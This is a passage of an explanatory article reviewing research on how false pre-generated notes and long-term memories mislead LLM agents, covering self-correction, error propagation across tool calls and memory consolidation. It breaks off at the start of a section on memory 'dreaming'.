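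Kwon built these scenarios by hand and used only a few dozen requests, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks. But the wording had a large effect. A worker that writes its most likely guess into the prepared notes as "The user is travelling to Porto" has produced the kind of sentence these models acted on.

In that test, the memory was the agent's only information about Alice's clearance. When Kwon added a company directory that gave the correct clearance, the three models in the follow-up test made no wrong approvals. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), however, describes agents that act on out-of-date memories, such as a user's former "usual airline", even when the current context contains the right answer.

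The difference may be that Kwon's directory was clearly the better authority. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting facts attributed to different sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. A source label may therefore help a model choose between two claims but do little to make it doubt a single claim. A prepared note often has no source label, and on some points there is no competing claim to compare it with.

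Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt. Models with this preference would favour a false note that the software places at the top of the prompt over later search results. The preference doesn't explain the error about Tyson's birth date, because the search that returned the correct date came before the note.

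### Generated and retrieved passages

Models may also rely more on text written by models than on text written by people. The best-known evidence comes from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each model received a question and two passages of about 100 words, one from Wikipedia and one that the model itself had written as background for the question. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one passage led to the right answer, matched the passages' lengths and randomised their order.

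The models answered 71% to 95% of the questions correctly when only the generated passage was right, but 15% to 22% when only the retrieved passage was right. Each model had answered all the questions in this second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. The second group made up about 8% to 9% of the original questions.

The researchers then tested whether the model favors generated passages because they match the answer it would give without any passage. They selected questions on which this unaided answer differed from the answers in both the generated and the retrieved passage. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 still took its answer from the generated passage 68% of the time, compared with 13% for the retrieved passage and less than 1% for its unaided answer. Matching the unaided answer was therefore not the main reason the model favored generated passages.

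Similarity to the question and completeness explained the preference better. Generated passages were more similar to the question than retrieved ones, with about twice as much overlapping wording on one dataset, and the preference was stronger where the gap in similarity was larger. They were also more complete, because the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into fixed lengths, often in the middle of a thought. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, the preference shrank. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always following the generated passage, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 0.61 to 0.26 on one dataset.

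Later work supports these explanations more than it supports a general preference for machine-written text. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human passages with the same information in a different style. When the models answered questions from pairs of passages, they showed no overall preference for their own writing, and factual accuracy significantly influenced their answers. They tended to prefer passages closely aligned with the question, which agrees with the earlier result.

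*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared several ways of condensing the same retrieved documents, some with a language model and some without. Once the comparison accounted for how much relevant content each method kept, using a language model did not predict accuracy.

If so, a prepared note has an advantage because of its content, whoever wrote it. The worker tries to predict the question and writes something close to an answer, while a search result may be a fragment that needs interpretation. In the World Cup run, the agent's searches had returned nothing that could compete with the worker's finished answer.

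### The self-correction blind spot

Models are also worse at correcting an error in their own part of the conversation than one in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by placing the same error in each position, letting the model continue, and checking whether it reached the right result. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's reply already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer.

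The blind spot is the share of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A score of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The tests included about 2,000 problems, ranging from trivial questions to multi-step solutions.

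These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but did not use it. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most examples in the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined contained no words of this kind, because people write and prefer polished answers. In two of the datasets made from the output of reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 to 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. On one set of word problems, the trained model recovered from 36.3% of errors in its own turn and 55.6% of those in the user's turn, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%, down from 97% before the training.

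Reasoning models had a blind spot close to zero, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The 64.5% average therefore describes non-reasoning models, mostly older ones.

This evidence also comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models saw their own natural mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on how many they could have corrected on their own, but it also shows that models do not reliably catch an error just because it is in the user's turn.

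### Where the note appears

Whether the blind spot applies to a prepared note depends on how the software presents it. Tsui's result predicts that a model with a large blind spot will rarely correct the note if it appears as an earlier message from the assistant, but should correct it more often if it appears in a user's message. Tool results and stored memories are also presented as outside material, so models might correct them more often too, but Tsui did not test either.

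Lin and colleagues instead put their notes in a block of memory, and in their system an agent's core memory is part of the initial system instructions. Developers use system instructions for things the model should take as given, so the model might trust a note there even more than one in an assistant message. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared the two.

A note can be presented as the model's own work by labelling it or by placing it in the model's turn, and the two can have different effects. Tsui limits the claim to conversational roles because the design cannot separate authorship from a text's position in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged their own actions more leniently when the actions appeared in an earlier assistant turn, but that stating who had written them did not have this effect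 by itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels did affect judgments. Models scored identical text 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label credited it to them rather than to someone else.

The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Khullar and colleagues mostly asked about correctness and risk, while the other study's scores covered qualities such as originality. It is safer for developers to assume that a heading such as "your earlier notes" might increase trust in the text, and that placing the text in an assistant turn probably will.

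### False statements in a chain of thought

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step in a chain of thought before they answer, and a false note could enter that chain as if it were another step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well nine open reasoning models recover when someone tampers with their chain of thought.

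The experiment used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all of the models had previously solved. Each model's correct reasoning was cut at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and one of seven changes was made. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and counted as having recovered if at least five of those attempts reached the right answer.

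The models recovered almost completely in most cases, for all seven kinds of change. In the logic problems, for example, eight of the nine models still answered correctly 94% to nearly 100% of the time after one wrong step. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each, their accuracy was 85% to 99%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% to 46%.

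The seven changes differed more in how much "Wait" helped and in how much extra reasoning recovery took:

| Change to the reasoning | Gain in recovery from adding "Wait" (percentage points) | Change in length of reasoning, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 1 | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | 3 | −44% |
| Random characters | 2 | +6% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | 3 | +167% |
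| Wrong step | 1 | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | 1 | +18% |
| Start of an unrelated chain of thought | 21 | +35% |

The gains are averages across models on the logic problems, for changes made 10% of the way through. Most models already recovered from wrong steps and false facts, which left little room for improvement.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems, although it introduced no deliberate error. In a separate check, 92% to 98% of sampled paraphrases were equivalent to the original reasoning. But only 7% of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with about 15% in a normal chain of thought. The share stayed at about 8% when the model continued from the paraphrase, whereas it rose sharply after most of the other changes.

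That result may matter more for prepared notes than the high recovery rates do. A worker's note is a rewrite, and models tend to remove doubt when they rewrite. The executor may then continue in the same confident style and stop sooner. However, von Recum and colleagues tested paraphrases of the model's own reasoning, not notes from a separate worker.

The high recovery rates come from favourable conditions. The models could already solve every problem, and the full problem was still in the prompt. They could check a wrong step by redoing the arithmetic. An executor can't work out the date of Fury's first defeat by reasoning, and one told to answer in a single sentence has little room to reason.

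The choice of executor also matters. In one test, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue from another's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it took over from the smallest model, but the smallest model recovered in only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B. This is a concern for systems like Letta's, in which a strong model can prepare notes for a cheaper one. The strong model may make fewer errors, but the cheaper one has to catch those that remain.

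### When the model knows the fact

An executor can repeat a false statement even when it would give the correct fact if asked separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in mathematical reasoning in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, giving 2,500 problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model found the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question, which the small model answered without seeing its earlier reasoning.

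If the small model then got the fact right, the researchers called the original error a context-sensitive factual hallucination. For the Instruct model, the results were:

| Result | Share of all 2,500 problems |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.32% |
| Model got the fact right when asked separately | 22.76% |
| Step conflicted with the context | 7.12% |
| Model got the fact wrong again | 3.80% |

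The paper's figure of nearly 70% comes from the second row, which accounts for 68% of the errors. When another large model judged the same reasoning, the share was 59%, still the largest of any group.

The method probably overstates the effect of context somewhat. A model that gets a fact wrong once may get it right on a second attempt by chance, and the separate question singles out the disputed fact. Another test in the same paper doesn't have this problem. The researchers added irrelevant conditions to ordinary word problems without changing the answers, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the Instruct model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the Thinking model.

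Larger models show signs of something similar. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave agents memories of conversations with users who wanted emotional support. In later, unrelated sessions, the agents missed errors in mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's weaker poem 55% of the time instead of 21%. The conversations were harmless, and such effects appeared both with the agents' own notes and with raw transcripts.

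Knowing the right answer therefore gives an executor limited protection against a false note. A model that can name the 2018 World Cup winners when asked may never use that knowledge if its notes already contain an answer.

### Which causes apply to prepared notes

The evidence is strongest for causes that are part of the system's design, and weaker for tendencies that researchers have measured in other settings:

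| Possible cause | Evidence for prepared notes |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to recompute | Present in the executor's prompts, but Lin and colleagues did not measure its separate effect |
| Original context missing | Follows from the design whenever notes replace the context, but not when an agent keeps its earlier observations |
| Confident wording | Shown for stored memories in Kwon's small scenarios, and likely to apply to notes |
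| Close match to the question | Inferred from passages in question answering, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Self-correction blind spot | Inferred, and likely only if the note is in the model's own turn |
| Context overriding known facts | Inferred, mainly from small models doing mathematics |

The published runs in *IdleSpec* show executors using false notes, but they cannot show which of these causes was responsible. In the boxing run, the word "confirmed" may have made the Bivol date persuasive, or the executor may have been too small a model to sort out several conflicting dates. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to give an executor the same false note many times, changing only its wording, its position or the instruction to trust it.

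## How one wrong note spreads across tool calls

An agent may make a dozen or more tool calls on one task, and a prepared note can influence several of them. The note can affect what the agent searches for, which results it treats as relevant, when it stops looking, and what text it carries into the next step.

### Guessed names in a search query

*IdleSpec* includes a run in which the executor copied a guess straight into its searches. The task, from GAIA, was to find a contributor to OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library, who has the same name as a former Chinese head of government. The contributor had to have worked on the version that added support for Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines objects in images. The answer is Li Peng, also the name of the premier from 1987 to 1998. A reliable way to find it is to identify the version (4.0.0), get its full list of contributors, and compare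 it with a list of former premiers.

In the sleep-time run, the first search returned only part of the release information. The worker then wrote that the contributor might be Li Peng, Li Keqiang, Zhou Enlai or one of several others. All three were premiers, but the worker was guessing that a contributor shared one of their names. The executor next searched for "OpenCV Mask-RCNN contributor Li Keqiang Li Peng Zhou Enlai". After trying several variants of this query, the agent confirmed that a Li Peng was on the contributor list and submitted the right answer at step nine.

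The method reached the right answer in two of three runs. In the third, the agent gave up after 16 steps and answered "Unable to determine". The worker's list included the right name in some runs but not in others, and a query built from a list of names is unlikely to find someone who isn't on it. If the contributor had shared a name with Wen Jiabao, another former premier, a search for the three names above would probably have missed him.

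Even so, guessing did better than no preparation. The agent without idle-time work failed in all three runs. In the run that was printed, it decided at the start that it needed the author of the Mask R-CNN code, searched for that person more than ten times, and got conflicting names. It answered "Vadim Pisarevsky", a co-founder of OpenCV whose name matches no Chinese premier. An agent can get stuck on its own bad assumption, and in this case a lucky guess during idle time helped the prepared agent avoid that.

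The *IdleSpec* agent succeeded in all three runs. While its first search was still running, it drafted a plan to get the full contributor list once it had the version number. In a later plan in the same run, it suggested checking the name Li Peng, but by then a search had returned a contributor list with that name on it.

### Results, stopping and the next step

A note also changes how an agent interprets tool results. In the OpenCV run, the note helped by giving the agent three names to check against a long list of contributors, which would otherwise have been of little use for finding the author of one piece of code. In the boxing run, the note hurt by giving the executor a reason to dismiss the correct fight.

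Notes can make an agent stop too early or too late. In the World Cup run, the executor found a finished answer in its notes and never looked up the World Cup holder. In the failed OpenCV run, the agent kept searching for 16 steps without finding a match.

Each query and result becomes part of the context for the next step. A false statement may then appear in the note, in the query that repeated it, and in a search result that echoes the query. A model could treat the repetition as agreement between sources, although all three copies come from one guess. If the agent saves any of this text, the error can remain after the task ends.

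*FoE* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, describes errors as growing in trees, where each later error reuses a wrong value or assumption from an earlier one. Correcting the original error strongly reduced new errors, but correcting a later one usually did not stop them from appearing while the original was still in the context. If agents behave the same way, a developer who finds a bad search query should also find and correct the note that led to it.

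In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often research agents build on their own false claims. They split each run into single claims and planned actions, then had a model look for actions that seemed reasonable but relied on an earlier hallucination. Across five agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, 0.2% to 1.8% of actions relied on one. The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims, so most fabrications did not lead to an identifiable bad action.

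Those rates are low, but a run contains many actions. If actions were independent, the 1.1% rate measured for Google's Gemini agent would give a 50-action run a more than 40% chance of at least one such error. Zhan and colleagues also selected the test questions because agents tended to hallucinate on them, and the agents did not use pre-generated notes.

### The arithmetic of a shared note

Suppose that each step of a task goes wrong with probability p, that the errors are independent, and that any error spoils the answer. The probability of completing n steps correctly is

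(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02 and n = 20, this is 0.67. (The values here and below are illustrative, not measurements.)

Now suppose that the whole task also depends on one prepared note. The note is wrong with probability h, and the executor catches a wrong note with probability r. The note does no harm if it is right, which has probability 1 − h, or if it is wrong and the executor catches it, which has probability hr. The probability of success becomes

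(1 − h + hr)(1 − p)^n

With h = 0.15 and r = 0.2, the first factor is 0.88, and success falls to 0.59.

More reliable steps can't entirely make up for this, because the agent would succeed only 88% of the time even if every step were perfect. Catching more wrong notes, so that r rises to 0.8, would raise the success rate from 59% to 65%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same basic formula to calculate how long a task can be before success falls below one half. In the notation used here, the length is

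n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole step. An error rate of 2% gives 35 steps. With the shared note, success falls below one half after only 28.

The comparison so far leaves out the benefits of the note. If the note shortened the task from 20 steps to 13, the chance of success would be 0.88 × 0.98^13 = 0.68, slightly better than with no note at all. The formula also assumes that every uncaught error makes the task fail, but the false birth date in the boxing run did not change the answer.

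### Why voting does not remove the error

A common way to get more reliable answers is to run a model several times and take the majority answer. If runs are independent and each has a 0.67 chance of being right, at least three out of five are right 79% of the time, and with enough runs the majority is almost always right.

If all five runs read the same note, majority voting succeeds 68% of the time. Voting works as before in the 85% of cases where the note is right. When the note is wrong, a run succeeds only if it catches the error and then completes the other steps, a probability of 0.2 × 0.67, or 13%. At least three of the five runs do this only about 2% of the time, so voting does worse than a single run when the note is wrong. Adding more runs cannot raise the overall success rate above 85%, the chance that the note is right.

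(This assumes that each run has its own independent chance of catching the error. If the runs all catch it or all miss it together, the limit is 88%.)

A developer could write a separate note for each run but would lose much of the saving from preparing one note in advance. Separate notes would also help only if the workers made different mistakes.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on reasoning problems. Accuracy rose steadily as they added independent attempts to a majority vote. It gradually fell when the model instead read its previous attempt before each new one.

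### Self-conditioning

The formula assumes that p stays the same after an error. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. They scored each turn by checking whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so one wrong total did not make all later turns count as wrong.

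One study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, instructing them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the largest Qwen3 model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Part of that decline could come from the growing length of the context. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at that turn fell further as they injected more errors.

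They call this second effect self-conditioning: a model makes more errors when its context contains its earlier errors. They attribute this to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since another mistake becomes more likely after a series of mistakes.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

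Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Thinking mode (Qwen3) | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Step-by-step reasoning by prompt (Gemma 3) | Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose |
| Instruction to recheck the previous total | Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, while Qwen3 in thinking mode hardly changed |
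| Shorter history, with only the latest turns | Accuracy held up for longer |
| Majority vote at each turn (Gemma 3 12B) | Slight improvement |

When the Qwen3 models reasoned in thinking mode, they did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not affect them. An executor whose job is to use its notes can't ignore them in the same way. Shortening the history works for a running sum because each turn needs only the latest total, but it would not remove a note that the software adds to every prompt.

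Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside this artificial task, in failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step was a mistake often requires judgement.

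### When thinking is not enough

Thinking mode offers less protection when the wrong text is an attempt at the same problem, as a prepared note often is. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions to math, science, coding and puzzle problems, and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%.

Stronger models lost less accuracy. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 18.8%. Stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore accuracy on most of the benchmarks.

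The drafts also influenced how the models approached problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After a model read a wrong draft, its solutions were closer to that draft than the solutions it wrote without one, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

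These results look much worse than those of von Recum and colleagues, who found that models recovered almost completely on problems they could already solve. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong open models sometimes got wrong, which may explain much of the difference. If so, false notes would do the most damage on hard questions, where preparation also seems most worthwhile.

A model that usually solves a problem may still fail it after seeing errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared each model's accuracy on a problem with a clean context to its accuracy when its earlier turns contained two wrong answers. Across spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between the two was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.13, too low to distinguish from no relationship.

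These experiments injected many wrong answers into a model's history or gave it complete wrong solutions, and none used notes from a sleep-time worker. They therefore can't show how much one false date in a memory block would raise the error rate, but they give reason to think a wrong note may cause mistakes beyond the one it contains.

### Correct sums and a wrong count

An agent can also process every new input correctly while carrying a wrong value from step to step. Serval (2026) scored these two abilities separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, it wrote how many records it had seen, copied a code and added two numbers. The count depends on the previous line, while the code and the sum depend only on the current record.

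The model made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. In a separate set of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, around step 100. The model carried on from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it. When a reminder with the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

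Checking each sum would not have caught the wrong count. Similarly, in the boxing run, the worker correctly calculated Fury's age on the date in the note, but the date was wrong.

Extra text could also cause counting errors, even when it contained no false statement about the count. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Errors in the codes and sums stayed below 1%, about the same as without the block.

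An accurate block did similar damage. It listed the codes the model had already seen, which reduced errors in recognising repeated records by about three-quarters on one of the two test machines, but it also disrupted the count in every run. A prepared note might likewise help with one part of a task and interfere with another, even if everything in it is true.

Reminders worked best when Serval repeated them. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, a reminder before each record prevented every counting error. With a single reminder after the first error, the count returned to the right value and stayed there until the end in only four of 15 runs.

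The experiment used one small model and a very simple counting task that required the model to carry the previous value forward. The correct values in the reminders also came from a program that already had them. An agent that has lost track of a fact about the world may have no such source.

### Errors passed between agents

Later model calls sometimes correct earlier errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the original prompt and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them for hallucination from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a model as judge.

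In 250 chains of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the later models deleted or distorted some true claims.

The improvement is not all due to correction, because the models answered in the same order in every chain. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for third answers, so the decline in scores partly reflects a change from a high-scoring model to a low-scoring one. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, still better than the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, but by less than the main result suggests.

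Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims when one model handed its answer to the next:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Hallucination preserved | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

The correction rate rose from 31.8% at the first handover to 38.6% at the second. The design also included chains with deliberately injected errors, which would be the closest match to a false note, but Jamshidi and colleagues report no separate results for them. The study therefore gives no recovery rate for a known error planted at the start.

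If an executor caught 35% of wrong notes instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the formula would give a success rate of 0.60 instead of 0.59. Even 35% may be too high for prepared notes, because the models in these chains were revising an answer and always had the original prompt. An executor in the original sleep-time design may see only the rewritten context and be told not to redo the work.

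## What happens to wrong notes in long-term memory

A memory that an assistant saves after a conversation is also pre-generated context. As in sleep-time compute, a model writes it before anyone knows which questions it will help answer, but the memory may stay in use for months. An error in it therefore has more time to do harm, but also more chances to be removed when the system rewrites, replaces or deletes the memory.

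Most memory systems work in four stages. Take again the user who mentioned a conference in Lisbon and later asked about trams in Porto.

- Extraction: a model decides what to save from the conversation and writes "The user is travelling to Porto."
- Updating: the user books a hotel in Lisbon, so the system should find the old note and replace it.
- Retrieval: the user asks what to pack, and the software searches the notes and adds the closest matches to the prompt.
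- Answering: the model reads the notes and suggests clothes for Porto.

The answer alone would not reveal which of these stages had failed.

### Scores for each stage

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores extraction, updating and answering separately. It leaves out retrieval because that step rarely involves a model generating text. The data are invented conversations with 20 fictional users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. The main version has about 30,000 turns, 14,948 facts that a system should handle correctly, and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked a sample of more than half the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

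Some of the facts are traps, false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't react to. The memory system should ignore them. They test whether a model's own unsupported statement can become a memory.

| System | Facts it should have stored and did | Accuracy of what it stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 35% |
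| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 54% |
| mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 53% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 55% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 67% |

The systems made a wrong update in about 1% of cases at most. Usually they made no update at all, and Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction. If a system never stored a user's old job title, it has nothing to replace when the user gets promoted.

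MemOS stored the most facts and answered the most questions correctly, but it also ignored the smallest share of traps, at 45%. Memobase, which stored very little, ignored 81%. In a longer version of the test, padded with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens per user, MemOS ignored 29%. A system that saves more of what users tell it seems likely to also save more of the assistant's mistakes.

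MemOS shares several authors with the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The comparison also can't show how much harm a particular bad record causes, because the systems differ in many ways.

### Following a planted error

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in a memory system and tracked them. They used conversations that included images and chose questions the system already answered correctly. They then changed the record behind each answer, either removing the fact (an omission) or replacing it with a plausible wrong value (a distortion). The system processed the rest of the conversation, merging and retrieving records as usual, and answered the question again at the end.

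Replaying a conversation can change an answer by chance, so Jiang and colleagues ran each test a second time with a harmless edit, usually reordering the record's sentences.

| | Omission | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the harmless edit | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the bad record | 62% | 97% |

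Some errors vanished because a later merge restored the correct fact. Others stayed but did no harm, usually because the fact also appeared elsewhere. A distortion led to a wrong answer 71% of the time when no other record or image supplied the fact, and 12% of the time when one did. A sleep-time note that replaces its source is closer to the 71% case, since the executor has nothing else to read.

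The samples were small, especially for errors involving images or updates, which had only 11 or 12 cases per type. Each test also contained only one planted error, while a real memory may contain several that support one another.

The model was poor at finding these errors afterwards. In a few dozen cases where a distortion had caused a wrong answer, the model found nothing wrong two thirds of the time when it wasn't told the answer was wrong. When it was told, it mostly attributed the mistake to the answering stage, because the record it had quoted seemed to support the answer.

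Going back to the original conversation can restore details missing from a memory record. In one example, a user had learned that placing warehouses near airports can cut delivery lead times by 20–40%. The edited record gave the reduction only as "a significant amount", and the system repeated that in its answer. The model approved this answer on review because it matched the record. A separate check found that the record contained no figure, so the system rewrote the record from the original conversation and recovered the 20–40% range.

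### Why rewriting makes notes worse

An agent's memory can become wrong even if nobody plants an error in it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied memory consolidation, the rewriting of stored notes into shorter or more general ones. Their agents turned past work into general lessons and kept revising them.

Their clearest test used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, with the lessons in its prompt, it solved only 10 of the same 19. (The paper's abstract states that it failed on 54%, but that is roughly the share it still solved.)

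Luck may explain part of that drop, since the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to get right. In a larger test that is less open to this objection, average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The lessons got worse between the first and tenth rounds, although every solution they were drawn from was correct.

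To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do at each update. It worked through 400 solved puzzles, one per update, and then tried new ones:

| Memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Notes that the model can rewrite in place | 43.2% |
| Notes it can only add to, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Notes it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
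| Notes it can only add to, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Raw records of the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting notes in place the most damaging single step, but its results don't clearly show that rewriting does more harm than the influence of earlier notes. Banning edits while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes from a model that could only add notes gained 20.0. The results for the three restricted versions also have no error bars, and the ordinary rewriting method's scores varied by several points between runs.

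The last step in the table partly reflects the format of the records. Records scored 76.6% when they contained solutions as code, but 70.4% when the solutions were in plain language, which is about the same as the best set of notes.

Repeated rewriting compounds errors because each version is the source for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite preserves a given detail 99% of the time. The detail then has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of surviving 50 rewrites and a 2% chance of surviving 400. If the model wrote every version from the original record instead, the chance would stay at 99%.

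A rewrite may also drop the conditions from a rule that applies to only one kind of puzzle, and the model then reads the broader rule when it decides how to interpret the next example. In a simulated shop, one stored procedure led an agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought the item. Removing only that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

If each update does some damage, fewer updates should do less, and the results mostly fit this. With ordinary rewriting, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when the model updated its notes after every puzzle, 47.8% when it updated them after every eight, and 59.0% after every 32. Larger batches also let the model compare more examples before writing a rule. However, hiding the earlier notes stopped helping when the model worked in batches of eight, and it wrote so many duplicate notes that they eventually overflowed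 its context window.

Newer models don't escape the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete notes:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

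The best score is picked from several checkpoints and partly reflects luck, so comparing it with the last column exaggerates the decline. Two models ended up scoring 10 points lower than they did without memory, one scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher. The test had 50 puzzles, so 10 points is five puzzles.

Long prompts alone do not explain the decline, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered some of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the instructions it found were to treat memory as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

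### Dreaming

Anthropic has reported better results from dreaming, a scheduled process that rewrites an agent's memory. While rewriting its notes, Claude can compare them with transcripts of past sessions. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how this corrected a false note from a game of Pokémon Red.

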